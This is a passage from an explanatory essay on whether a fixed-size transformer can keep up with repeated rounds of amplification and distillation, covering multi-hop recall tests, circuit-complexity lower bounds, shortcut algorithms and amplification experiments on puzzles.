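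Greenblatt kept real facts but chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. He also compared questions that differ mainly in one step that depends on the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time when asked to add two facts, such as an atomic number and an age at death, which it can look up in parallel. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, it was right only 7.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but a drop this large from one additional lookup is strong evidence that the order of the steps matters, not just the number of facts.

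Another test put a table for each hop in the prompt, so Opus 4.5 could find every answer by matching text. With the question and tables repeated, it answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and four-hop questions correctly more than 75% of the time. The same model does worse than Opus 4 on questions that require memory, so recall accounts for much of the difficulty. This may be because recalling a fact takes several layers, or because the second fact is stored in layers that the computation has already passed by the time the first is ready.

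The mathematics results separate the two less cleanly. Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K test with altered names and numbers, which makes memorized answers useless. The larger Qwen model's immediate score fell from 39.9% to 30.4%, while its advantage from written steps grew slightly, from 53.9 to 59.8 percentage points. Memorized answers therefore don't explain the advantage, but they can inflate immediate scores. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80 to 90% of older, widely published competition problems correctly, regardless of difficulty. He took this as a sign that the model had seen the answers, so he assembled the set of 907 problems.

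### Whether newer models fit more into a pass

The measured ceiling on multi-hop questions has risen. GPT-4, from 2023, could answer about a tenth of two-hop questions, while Gemini 3 Pro could answer more than half of them and a third of three-hop questions. Progress has been uneven, with Opus 4.5 scoring lower than Opus 4. Anthropic, Claude's developer, reports that its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview can solve much longer mathematics problems at a 50% success rate when it can write out its reasoning than when it can't, but publishes no figures for the gap. It also says that the model gets some benefit from filler, almost entirely through parallel work.

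Greater depth probably explains little of the rise, since the depth of a single pass has grown so slowly, at least among models with public weights. Redwood Research puts the depth of every such model that reasons in writing below 17,000 operations. The developers of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude don't publish their models' depth, but Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that figure. Among the models Kurtulush tested, Llama-3.1-8B has more layers than Qwen-2.5-7B (32 against 28) but scored lower on GSM8K when answering immediately (13.8% against 23.1%). Training and other design choices evidently make a large difference to how well a network uses its layers.

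Some recent designs do add depth. Kimi-K3, an open Chinese model, has more serial operations per layer than a standard transformer because of how it carries information along the text. Redwood Research suggests that a deeper architecture may be one reason the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of earlier models, but the cause is unclear.

If H asks two subquestions at each level and the second depends on the first, a tree only two levels deep needs four unaided answers in a row, and every language model in the multi-hop tests was at or near chance on four-hop questions. The multi-hop scores are probably too pessimistic for a distilled model, because the tested models had seen at most a few examples in the prompt, whereas a distilled model would have trained on exactly the kind of question it had to answer. After training on one task, the small networks of He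 and colleagues tracked 30 operations with four layers. But that task allows operations to be combined in pairs, and H's subquestions may not allow this.

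## Whether fitting one round guarantees fitting the next

The argument for a fixed-size network needs an induction step showing that if the network can reproduce one round's answers, it can also reproduce the next round's. Questions about transit systems are too vague to test this step. In other tasks, H's part is simple enough to write down exactly, and for some of these tasks there are theorems about what happens as the rounds continue.

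### Adding up the depths

Let n be the length of the question and r the number of rounds, so that A(r) is the model after r rounds. Suppose a circuit of depth d can give the unaided answers of A(0), H's splitting and combining takes a circuit of depth s, and H sends out all the subquestions at once. When one circuit feeds into another, their depths add up:

depth of A(r) ≤ d + s + s + … + s = d + r × s

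If d and s don't grow with n and r is a fixed number such as 10, the total doesn't grow with n either. The number of gates also stays polynomial, because a ten-level tree needs the same number of copies of the bottom circuit for every n. So if A(0) and H's part are both in TC0, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits with majority gates can solve, then A(10) is in TC0 too. If some subquestions depend on the answers to others, the total is larger but still doesn't grow with n.

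This changes when longer questions need more rounds. With d = 5 and s = 3, the sum comes to:

| Rounds needed | Depth for n = 1,024 | Depth for n = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 35 |
| log₂ n | 35 | 65 |
| n | 3,077 | 3,145,733 |

If A(r) is in TC0, so is A(r+1), so by induction A(r) is in TC0 for every r. This induction is valid and closely resembles the one the argument needs, but it gives each round its own constant depth, and the constants may keep rising. The developers' network has a fixed number of layers, which would have to be enough for all the rounds.

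The sum is still only an upper bound. Showing that the induction step fails requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no network of a given size can do the task by any method.

### One more table to look up

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a lower bound for a task much like the treasure hunt. The prompt contains L tables z₁ to z_L, a starting number i₀, and a query with parts w₁, w₂ and so on. Each lookup after the first uses the previous result together with one part of the query:

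i₁ = z₁(i₀)

i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁)

i₃ = z₃(w₂, i₂), and so on up to i_L

The network has to output i_L. The tables come in reverse order, so the prompt begins with the table for the last lookup, which is also the largest, and ends with the query.

This task is easy for amplification. H asks a copy of the model for the result one step earlier and then looks up a single entry, so each round adds one lookup.

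The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, in which a token can use information only from itself and the tokens before it. Leading language models work this way. Let B again be the number of attention heads in a layer, times the size of each head, times the bits of precision. A network with L layers can't do the task with L tables whenever

B ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

where n is the length of the prompt in tokens. A network with L + 1 layers can do it with a fixed number of heads, heads whose size is a power of log n, and numbers of about log n bits.

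If the network stays at 12 layers, B only has to grow like a power of log n when there are 11 tables. With 12 tables, B has to exceed n^(1/2^48), which eventually outgrows every power of log n. H adds only one lookup in the new round, but that lookup turns a task that a narrow network can do into one that needs a far wider network. The induction step is therefore false for networks that stay narrow as prompts get longer, and the proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about complexity classes.

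Chen and colleagues prove this by modeling the network as a game. Players stand in a line, each holding one part of the prompt, and in each layer they exchange messages whose length depends on B. The player with the query must give the answer. Because information only flows from earlier tokens to later ones, a player with an early table can reply to requests but can't remember them for the next exchange. After L exchanges, there are always two versions of the largest table that produce the same messages but require different answers. The player with the query can't tell them apart, so it must get at least one wrong.

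The theorem barely constrains real networks, as Kurtulush's calculation for a 28-layer model showed. Even with two layers, the exponent is 1/256, so for a million-token prompt B only has to exceed about 1.06, which it does in every real network. A two-layer network with the 28-layer model's B of 57,344 would be certain to fail only on prompts of about 10^1218 tokens.

The result also depends on which way information flows. In an encoder, where every token can use every other token, a number of layers proportional to log L is enough, presumably because the network can join neighbouring tables in pairs. A decoder that writes down each result before looking up the next needs only one layer.

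Chen and colleagues could avoid unproved assumptions because decoders have this weakness. They report that the best lower bounds for general constant-depth circuits with majority gates require only slightly more than n connections between gates, while a circuit that imitates a single attention layer already needs about n². These bounds therefore can't rule out even a small transformer, so the next example needs an assumption.

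### Halving a list of shuffles

Suppose the question is a list of n shuffles of five cards, and H has to name the single shuffle with the same effect. H splits the list in half, asks a separate copy of the model about each half, and combines the replies. Five cards have 120 possible orders, so combining two replies means looking up one of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries in a table. The table is the same size however long the list is, and the two halves can be solved in parallel.

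Each round doubles the length of list the model can handle, so a list of 1,024 shuffles takes ten levels and one of about a million takes twenty. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) uses the same balanced tree for a puzzle about tracing coloured lines, whose stages each rearrange five rows, and finds that depth grows with the logarithm of the number of stages. This places the problem in NC1, where depth may grow with log n.

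The problem is also complete for NC1, so it is as hard as anything in that class. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) credits this result to David Barrington, who proved it in the 1980s by showing that a list of shuffles can imitate a circuit. To test whether conditions P and Q both hold, take two shuffles a and b whose order matters and write down four instructions:

1. Do a if P holds.
2. Do b if Q holds.
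3. Undo a if P holds.
4. Undo b if Q holds.

If either condition fails, everything cancels and the cards return to their original order. If both hold, the cards end up in a different order, because a and b don't cancel when they alternate. P and Q can be the results of such lists too. Every layer of gates makes the list four times as long, so a circuit whose depth is a multiple of log n becomes a list of polynomial length. With five cards, this nesting can continue indefinitely. With four, the leftover effect disappears after a few levels, and constant-depth circuits can solve the problem, although H's part looks the same.

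If one fixed-depth network could compute the combined result of any list of five-card shuffles, however long, then the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 would be equal. *Applicative theories can count* (Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis, November 10, 2026) lists the relationship between the two as open. No proof that they differ seems to have appeared by early December.

Researchers generally expect the classes to differ, but one result is a reason for caution about this. Aaronson (2026) says in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain search problems must take, and that this lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%.

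The small networks that He and colleagues trained on a version of this problem handled three levels of the halving tree with two layers, nearly five with four and nearly seven with eight. Going from four layers to eight added about as many levels as going from two to four, though better training might have let all of these networks handle more.

### A tree that no fixed transformer can match

The failure is certain for another family of trees, which involves statements of the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃ there is an x₄ …", followed by a list of conditions such as "x₁ is 1, or x₂ is 0, or x₄ is 1". Every variable is 0 or 1, and the task is to decide whether the statement is true. The statement can be read as a game in which two players take turns setting the variables and one of them tries to make every condition hold.

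H handles the first variable by asking two subquestions, one with x₁ = 0 and one with x₁ = 1. If the statement begins with "for every", H answers yes when both replies are yes. If it begins with "there is", one yes is enough. When all the variables have values, H checks that each condition holds. Each of these steps has constant depth, and the tree has one level per variable.

Deciding such statements is a standard complete problem for PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in n, with no limit on time. If H can do any polynomial-time work, H can first translate any other PSPACE problem into a statement of this form, so trees of polynomial depth can solve everything in PSPACE.

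They can't solve more than that, as long as the length of the questions stays polynomial. A computer can work through a tree one branch at a time, storing only the questions between the top and its current position. With 100 variables, the tree has about 10^30 questions at the bottom, but the computer only has to store about a hundred at once.

A fixed transformer can't match all of these trees, and the reason is a chain of known results:

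- One forward pass stays inside uniform TC0. Uniform means, as *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) defines it, that the same algorithm can generate the circuit for every input length. A transformer meets this condition if it uses the same weights at every length and has a simple rule for encoding positions.
- TC0 lies inside L, the class of problems solvable with memory proportional to log n. *Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (2026) gives the standard ordering, in which L in turn lies inside P, the problems solvable in polynomial time.
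- L is strictly smaller than PSPACE, as Antonelli and colleagues note. With polynomial memory, a computer can run any program that uses logarithmic memory on that program's own text and then give the opposite answer. No program limited to logarithmic memory can agree with it everywhere.

A fixed transformer cannot decide every statement, because that would put all of PSPACE in L, which the last result rules out. This argument does not depend on whether TC0 and NC1 differ.

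Iterated amplification trains new weights every round, but a network of fixed size has only finitely many possible settings of those weights. Seven billion weights of 16 bits each, for example, allow 2^(112 billion) settings. Suppose that for every r, some setting gave the right answer to all statements with up to r variables. There are infinitely many values of r, so one setting would have to work for infinitely many of them. That setting would then be right about every statement, which is impossible.

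If the network is large enough to begin with, there must therefore be a last round r that fits. The network can hold A(r) but not A(r+1), even though H has only combined two yes-or-no replies. This is a counterexample to the induction step, because the argument's first three steps all hold and its conclusion is false.

The proof doesn't show which round is the last to fit. Ten rounds may well fit, since ten variables have only 1,024 combinations of values and a wide network could check them all in parallel. The proof also doesn't apply if developers enlarge the network as questions get longer, because each length can then have its own weights and the circuits no longer have to be uniform.

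Writing out reasoning may not be enough to match these trees either. Chen and colleagues cite earlier proofs that transformers with a chain of thought can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm. A chain of polynomial length can't do more than that, because it consists of polynomially many forward passes. So it could match the trees if and only if P equals PSPACE.

### Expanding a permanent row by row

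The permanent of a square matrix provides a different kind of limit. Suppose a company has n workers and n jobs, and a table with a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere. The permanent of the table is the number of ways to give every worker a different job that they can do. H can work it out by trying each job for the first worker and asking a copy of the model how many ways there are to assign the rest. In general, for a matrix M with top row m₁, …, mₙ,

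perm(M) = m₁ × perm(M₁) + m₂ × perm(M₂) + … + mₙ × perm(Mₙ)

where M₁ is what remains of M without its top row and first column, M₂ is what remains without its top row and second column, and so on. For two workers and two jobs, with rows (a, b) and (c, d), this gives ad + bc. H's part is one row of multiplications and a sum, and the tree repeats it about n times.

A 20-by-20 matrix has 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10^18 complete assignments. But many of the subquestions repeat, because each depends only on which columns are left, so only 2^20 = 1,048,576 are different. No known method does much better in general, and Aaronson puts the best known upper bound on the size of a circuit for the permanent at about 2^n.

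The determinant has almost the same formula, except that the signs alternate. Its tree would have the same shape and number of questions. But many terms in a determinant cancel, and Gaussian elimination takes only about n³ operations. So whether a short method exists can depend on a single sign in H's instructions.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that no polynomial-size algebraic circuit computes the permanent. Lance Fortnow explains the result in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the complexity theory blog Computational Complexity. An algebraic circuit starts from variables and constants, adds and multiplies, and can reuse intermediate results. VP consists of families of polynomials, with polynomially many variables and polynomial degree, that circuits with polynomially many gates can compute. VNP consists of exponentially large sums of polynomials from VP. Leslie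 Valiant showed in the 1970s that the permanent is complete for VNP, so proving that it has no polynomial-size circuit is equivalent to proving VP ≠ VNP.

Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of 2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)) gates for some constant c. This equals n raised to a power that grows like the cube root of log n, so the bound grows slightly faster than any polynomial. OpenAI's exponent is slightly smaller, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The proofs cover all number systems except those in which 1 + 1 = 0, where plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant.

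These bounds limit a circuit's size, not its depth. With unlimited size, two steps are enough, since a circuit whose gates take any number of inputs can compute the products for all n! assignments in parallel and then add them up. Adding layers doesn't help unless the total size grows faster than any polynomial. Fortnow also mentions that any circuit in VP can be converted to one of polynomial size whose depth grows only like (log n)², which is about 100 for n = 1,000 with base-2 logarithms. So for polynomials of this kind, a short method can always become fairly shallow, though not constant in depth.

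The bounds also apply only to circuits of additions and multiplications. A transformer can compare numbers, round them and work on individual digits, which may allow methods that no algebraic circuit can carry out. Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply the corresponding result for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Zhou's *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) derives VP ≠ VNP by another route, but its lower bound for circuits with two-input logic gates is only slightly above linear.

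An older result does show that a transformer with one fixed set of weights can't learn to compute permanents of every size, although each round of the expansion is a row of products and a sum. According to Antonelli and colleagues, uniform TC0 is strictly smaller than the counting hierarchy, a class built up from questions about whether at least half of exponentially many candidates pass a test. The permanent can be used to answer such questions, so if uniform constant-depth circuits could compute it, even for tables of zeros and ones, the whole hierarchy would be contained in TC0.

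### Typical questions

All of these theorems are about networks that have to be right on every input, so they hold even if a network gives only one wrong answer at some input length. A distilled model that was wrong about one question in a thousand would be a great success, and none of the proofs above directly rules it out.

For lists of shuffles, typical questions turn out to be as hard as the worst ones. Take any list g₁, g₂, g₃ and disguise it with random shuffles r₁, r₂ and r₃:

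g₁r₁, r₁⁻¹g₂r₂, r₂⁻¹g₃r₃

Here r₁⁻¹ undoes r₁. The list as a whole is now completely random, but its combined effect is g₁g₂g₃ followed by r₃, so undoing r₃ gives the original answer. Suppose a network were right on 90% of random lists. One could then solve a difficult list almost without fail by disguising it many times and taking the most common answer. The extra work takes only constant depth. So if constant-depth circuits can't solve the problem, even with a different circuit for each length, a fixed network must fail on a substantial share of random lists once they are long enough.

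By contrast, almost every statement about variables is false if its conditions are random and far outnumber the variables, because no choice of values satisfies them all. A network that always answered "false" would be nearly perfect without any serial computation. Hard statements exist, but this sampling method almost never produces one.

We don't know where people's questions fall between these cases. The transit question breaks into independent parts, and an experienced planner might immediately recognise the answers to many of them. Tracing the consequences of a change through a large program is more like the list of shuffles, because each step can alter what the next one does.

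Amplification also changes which questions the model typically gets, since it has to answer H's subquestions as well as users' questions. If H checks a proposed design by searching for a case where it fails, H will ask mostly about unusual cases. A model could then be right on 99% of users' questions and still do badly on the subquestions that the next round depends on.

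## How a deep tree can become a shallow computation

The defender replied that a network can find a tree's answers without following the tree. No fixed network can do this for every tree, but several methods work for some trees, each only under certain conditions. A method that works in one round may stop working in the next.

### A tree that is really one sum

In another of the 2018 puzzles by Christiano and colleagues, X receives a table that gives each of the 64 six-digit binary strings a value of −1, 0 or 1. A question is a pattern such as `0**1**`, in which an asterisk matches either digit, and the answer is the sum of the values of all matching strings. H replaces the first asterisk with 0 and asks for the sum, does the same with 1, and adds the two answers. For a pattern of six asterisks, the tree has six levels and 127 questions, 64 of them at the bottom.

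Because H only ever adds, the order of the additions doesn't matter, and the whole tree comes to

answer = m(x₁)f(x₁) + m(x₂)f(x₂) + … + m(x₆₄)f(x₆₄)

where f(x) is the value of string x, and m(x) is 1 if x matches the pattern and 0 if it doesn't.

If the prompt lists all 64 values, one attention head can compute this almost exactly in one layer. A head gives each item in the prompt a score, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the items' values. Suppose a string scores 10 points for each of the pattern's fixed digits that it matches. All matching strings share the top score, and every other string scores at least 10 points less, which makes its weight at least 22,000 times smaller. The head therefore returns very nearly the average value of the matching strings. A pattern with w asterisks matches 2^w strings, so multiplying this average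 by 2^w gives the sum. The error is below 0.006, and rounding removes it.

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) build larger computations from the same ability to average over a chosen part of the prompt. X may have learned another method.

The tree collapses partly because H combines replies in the same way at every level. If H added the replies at some levels and took the larger one at others, a single sum could not replace the tree. Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, study trees in which replies can be combined differently at each question, as in a logical formula that mixes "and" with "or". They prove that a transformer with L − 1 layers can answer every such tree of depth L by working through one level per layer. No fixed number of layers is enough for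 all depths unless TC0 equals NC1.

The collapse also requires the prompt to list the bottom values. With 60 digits instead of six, the table would have about 10^18 entries, so the prompt could only give a rule for calculating them. H's part would be just as easy, but the attention head would have no list to average over.

A person can often check for this structure in advance by writing out what H does with the replies. In the transit example, H adds the construction, upkeep and disruption costs, so a deep tree of cost questions might flatten into one sum. A rule such as "reject the design if any district loses its service, unless another line covers it" doesn't flatten in the same way.

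### Grouping steps in pairs

A network can sometimes shorten even a chain of steps, by combining the steps before the chain's starting point is available. Liu, Ash and colleagues studied this in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) for finite-state machines, in which each input moves the machine from its current state to the next.

Take a robot in a corridor of three cells. It moves left (L) or right (R), and stays where it is if a wall blocks it. Each move can be written as a list of where it takes a robot that starts in cell 1, 2 or 3:

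R = (2, 3, 3)

L = (1, 1, 2)

Suppose the moves are R, R, L, R. A network can combine the first two and the last two in parallel:

R then R = (3, 3, 3)

L then R = (2, 2, 3)

Combining these two lists gives (3, 3, 3), so the robot ends in cell 3 wherever it started. Four moves take two stages of pairing, and doubling the number of moves adds one more stage.

Liu and colleagues proved that this works for every machine of this kind. For T inputs, the number of layers grows in proportion to log T, and the width depends only on the number of states. Many machines need only a constant number of layers. A single layer can count the ones in a list of bits and check whether the total is odd, and two layers are enough for a corridor of any length. The exceptions are machines that contain something like the five-card shuffles, which no constant number of layers can handle unless TC0 equals NC1.

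Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out a layer count for a more standard transformer. For n inputs to any one such machine,

4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers can handle 64 inputs and 80 layers can handle 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and about 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.)

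They also trained networks on A5, the set of 60 operations that He and colleagues used. For each network size, they recorded the longest list that the best network got right at least 95% of the time. Adding about five layers doubled that length, while doubling the width of a six-layer network increased it by only about seven operations.

A theorem in the same paper helps explain the difference. A network of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC0 if its width grows no faster than a power of the input length and the weights for each length are easy to compute. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, extra width within that limit can't make up for missing layers on the shuffling problem, at least once the lists are long enough.

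Even the treasure hunt becomes shorter if all the notes are in the prompt. One layer can find where each note's next note leads, which gives the network jumps of two notes. The next layer joins these into jumps of four, and the layer after that makes jumps of eight. Sanford and colleagues proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k such lookups, where the brackets mean rounding down. When they trained networks on chains of up to 16 lookups, four layers could handle 4 lookups, five could handle 8, and six could handle 16. A decoder can't do the same with the tables of Chen and colleagues, because each lookup there also depends on part of the query, which comes after the tables.

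Joining jumps also shows how X's nine layers could solve the 2018 puzzle about following a table of 64 items for k moves. The first six layers, which process the table before X sees the question, could build these jumps for every item:

| Layer | New jumps, in moves | Made by joining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 2 + 1, 2 + 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 + 4 |
| 4 | 12 and 16 | 8 + 4, 8 + 8 |
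| 5 | 32 | 16 + 16 |
| 6 | 48 | 32 + 16 |

The last three layers then look up at most one jump each. For k = 63 they take jumps of 3, 12 and 48, and for k = 45 they take jumps of 1, 12 and 32. This works for every k up to 63. Nine layers are therefore enough for what looks like 63 lookups in a row, though X may not have learned this method.

Grouping only helps if the combined effect of several steps has a short description. Three numbers are enough for the corridor. But describing what one stretch of a program with just 20 bits of memory does could take a list of about a million outcomes, one for each possible starting state. Merrill and Sabharwal point out a similar difficulty with multiplying a long list of matrices. Their transformers would have to multiply pairs of matrices at every stage, and it is unclear whether they can multiply even one pair if the entries can be any whole numbers.

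Some chains, such as working out a circuit's output from a description of its gates, probably have no such grouping. Merrill and Sabharwal note that transformers whose depth grows like log n, or even like a power of log n, can't compute that output unless every problem with a polynomial-time algorithm also has a very fast parallel one, which few researchers expect.

A person can judge a tree in advance by asking whether two neighbouring steps have a summary that doesn't depend on what came before them. They clearly do for shuffles, routes and running totals. It is much less clear that they do when H reads one reply and then decides what to ask next, because a summary would have to cover every reply H might have received.

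### Results that the weights can hold

Now suppose that the table of 64 items is the same in every question, and only the item and k change. There are 63 × 64 = 4,032 questions with k between 1 and 63, and the weights can store all the answers. The rounds do the serial work once, during training. In each round, the amplified system joins two jumps that the model can already make, and distillation puts the result into the weights. The finished model then needs only one lookup, however long the chain. A further round that extends k to 127 adds 4,096 answers to store but no serial depth.

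For a fixed table, the argument for a fixed-size network is nearly right. Each round adds one level and uses up some storage, which eventually runs out but may last for many rounds.

In the actual experiments, each context came with a new random table. There are about 10^89 ways to arrange 64 items, so tables almost never repeated and X couldn't have stored the answers. Its weights could hold a method for following any table, but it had to carry out that method again for each new table. All the work that depends on the new table has to fit into one forward pass, and no earlier round can do any of it in advance.

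Computational Complexity's *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) describes training in general as offline work that produces a circuit, represented by the learned weights. The post compares networks to TC0 circuits that can be different for each input length. Nobody has proved that such circuits can't solve every problem in NEXP, even though that class includes problems known to require exponential time. Proofs that a particular tree has no shortcut will therefore be rare, unless they assume one fixed network for all input lengths.

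Most real questions need both stored and new results. For example, a model can learn the costs of past tunnels because they are the same for everyone who asks, but it has to work out how a tunnel would affect a proposed timetable because that depends on the proposal. A person can usually tell the two kinds of result apart by asking whether someone could have answered the subquestion before the user's question arrived.

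It is harder to judge whether the model will have room for all the stored answers. A model that knows Tesla's age at death and every element's atomic number still needs two lookups to name the element whose atomic number equals that age. If a round of distillation trains it on the answer, radon, it needs only one. But with 1,000 people and 100 possible follow-up questions at each step, there are 100,000 answers after one step, 10 million after two and a billion after three. Stored answers can also go out of date, and then every answer built on them is wrong too.

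### Rules that are right most of the time

A network can also learn a rule that ignores most of the tree but gives the right answer to most questions. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found such a rule in how small language models add three-digit numbers. The models write the leftmost digit first, and that digit depends on whether the columns to its right produce a carry. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so a carry is certain. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units.

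Two of the models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, behaved as if they checked only the tens column and guessed when it came to 9. They got the first digit right in 95 to 98% of sums, and their mistakes were concentrated in the cases where the rule has to guess. With random digits, the tens add up to 9 one time in ten, so the rule should be right about 95% of the time. (Baeumel and colleagues predict 97.4%, but they count all 19 possible totals as equally likely.)

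The rule gets worse as the sums include more numbers. With four numbers, the tens column leaves the carry uncertain in three cases out of ten, and with eight numbers in seven out of ten. The models' accuracy fell steeply as the number of numbers in each sum grew. Constant-depth circuits can add eight numbers exactly, so a shallow method exists, but these models hadn't learned it.

Chess is a much larger example. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had the search program Stockfish evaluate about 15 billion moves, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. They then trained a 16-layer transformer to predict these evaluations without any search. By choosing the move with the best prediction, it reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people. It solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish.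 So one network compressed a great deal of search, though not all of it. More depth didn't close the gap. Among smaller networks with equal parameter counts, 16 layers solved 81.3% of puzzles and 32 layers solved 79.5%.

The remaining errors are mostly in hard positions. A similar model in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) solved 94% of puzzles overall but only 60% of the hardest group. Extra training on puzzles raised its score on the hardest group to 68% but lowered its playing strength by 258 rating points, so training on rare cases can make a model worse at ordinary ones. The paper attributes the drop to the difference between puzzles and the positions that come up in the model's own games.

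A network can get a rare position wrong even when it has enough layers to find the right answer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) worked out which move the 15-layer network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero would have chosen after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the right move and the final layer replaced it, usually with a quieter one. Many of these puzzles require a sacrifice, which is usually a bad move, and the later layers increasingly favour safe play. When the researchers pushed the network away from that preference, it solved 72% of the puzzles it had lost in this way.

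Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a position in which another Leela network gave a pawn capture a probability of 36% and an immediate checkmate only 29%. They traced this to features that gave too much weight to defence.

Rules like these work when most questions share some regularity, and they fail on the questions that break it. According to Yuan and colleagues, the usual result is many exact answers and a few very bad failures. A person can rarely tell in advance whether a tree allows such a rule, because that depends on which questions come up as well as on how H splits them. Testing the model afterwards helps only if the test includes the unusual cases, which may well include H's own subquestions.

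### Why a shortcut may not last another round

Suppose each round doubles the length of a list of shuffles. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, each doubling requires four more layers. A network with 80 layers has enough for 18 rounds, but round 19 needs 81. Better training might reduce the number of layers per doubling, but *T^2MLR* (2026) reports that the shallowest learnable method known for this task still needs log₂ n layers, or one per doubling. Pairing therefore only postpones the point at which the layers run out.

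In other cases the next round fits only with a different method. In the puzzle about following a table for k moves, each of the first six layers can at most double the longest jump, so the longest possible jump is 64 moves. The three question layers can then cover at most 3 × 64 = 192 moves. A round up to k = 127 is still possible, although the network has to store a different set of jumps, but going up to k = 255 isn't possible by this method.

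Yet a network could answer those questions another way, because every item returns to its starting place after at most 64 moves. If an item returns after 10 moves, 203 moves take it to the same place as 3. The network could store every jump of up to 64 moves, work out how long each item takes to return, divide k by that number and use the remainder. This might fit into the same nine layers. But it needs far more storage for each item, and a half-finished version may be no better than the old method, so gradual training might never produce it.

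The shortcut for odd and even counts has a different weakness. Liu and colleagues found that their networks apparently counted the ones and then relied on having learned which counts are odd, so they did badly on counts that were rare in training. The number of ones is nearly always between 35 and 65 in a list of 100 random bits, and between 80 and 120 in a list of 200. If a round doubles the list from 100 bits to 200, almost every count is therefore new. H can still supply correct answers by splitting the list in half, so the network can learn the new counts, but having learned the old ones helps little.

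Training may also fail to find a shortcut that exists. Liu and colleagues got above 99% accuracy on all the finite machines they tried, but they reported the best of 20 training runs, and the runs varied a great deal. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) tested a broader family of machines, for which shortcuts also exist. On sequences of 64 steps, training reached the target accuracy for just over half of these machines.

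Two networks can also give equally good answers in one round and differ in the next. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to work out the combined effect of a list of shuffles. Some learned to combine the shuffles in groups. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible results, and then used grouping to choose among the rest. The second method often did worse on long lists, and which one a model learned depended largely on chance. Li and colleagues could steer models towards either method with an extra training task, but they knew which methods to look for, and developers who train on people's questions about transit systems wouldn't.

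## Experiments that repeat amplification and distillation

Researchers have repeated amplification and distillation for many rounds on algorithmic puzzles, addition and Go, and since 2025 they have tried versions of this process on large language models. Most of the puzzles, addition problems and Go positions required an immediate answer, so these experiments come closest to testing whether a fixed-size network can keep up with repeated amplification.

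### Five puzzles and nine layers

Christiano and colleagues trained X on five kinds of puzzle. Besides following a table for k moves and adding up the strings that match a pattern, X had to do the following:

- Find the value of one variable, given 64 lines such as "p := 3" or "r := f(p, q)" and a table of values for f. H looks up the variable's definition, asks X for the values of the two variables in it, and looks up f.
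- Find the distance between two points on a map with 64 points and 128 one-way links. H asks X for the first point on the route, then for the distance from there.
- Find the label that belongs to a point's tree. The map consists of eight separate trees with 64 points in total, and one point in each tree carries a label. H asks X for a point on the way to the label and then asks about that point.

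H could look up single facts, such as one link or one entry in a table, and the facts it looked up were always correct. Training began with puzzles of size 8, and the size increased whenever X got at least 85% of its training answers right, until it reached 64. X had nine layers throughout.

The table compares these layers with the number of times H has to split a question before only single lookups remain. This count includes the last split, which H can often make without using X. The levels for the last three puzzles are estimates for maps and definitions drawn at random.

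| Puzzle at full size | Levels | Layers of X | Calls to H in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a table for up to 63 moves | 5 | 9 | 7,000 |
| Adding up strings that match a pattern | 6 | 9 | 10,000 |
| Value of a variable | Usually under 10, at most 56 | 9 | 6,000 |
| Distance between two points | About 6 | 9 | 24,000 |
| Label of a tree | A few; a tree has 8 points on average | 9 | 20,000 |

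So in a typical question, the levels didn't outnumber the layers.

The questions in the distance puzzle don't quite form a tree that ends in questions with no subquestions. To find the first point on a route, H asks X that same question, gets another candidate from X or from a random link, and keeps the closer one. X's answers improve because H keeps comparing them, even though the questions don't get any simpler. The table counts only the questions about distance.

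For the puzzle with k moves, Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy separately for k = 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63. The amplified system soon answered the smallest range correctly because H needs no help with it. X learned those answers, which let the amplified system answer the next range, and so on up to 63. All five ranges were in the training data from the start, so nobody had to schedule the rounds. Accuracy dropped each time the tables got bigger and then recovered.

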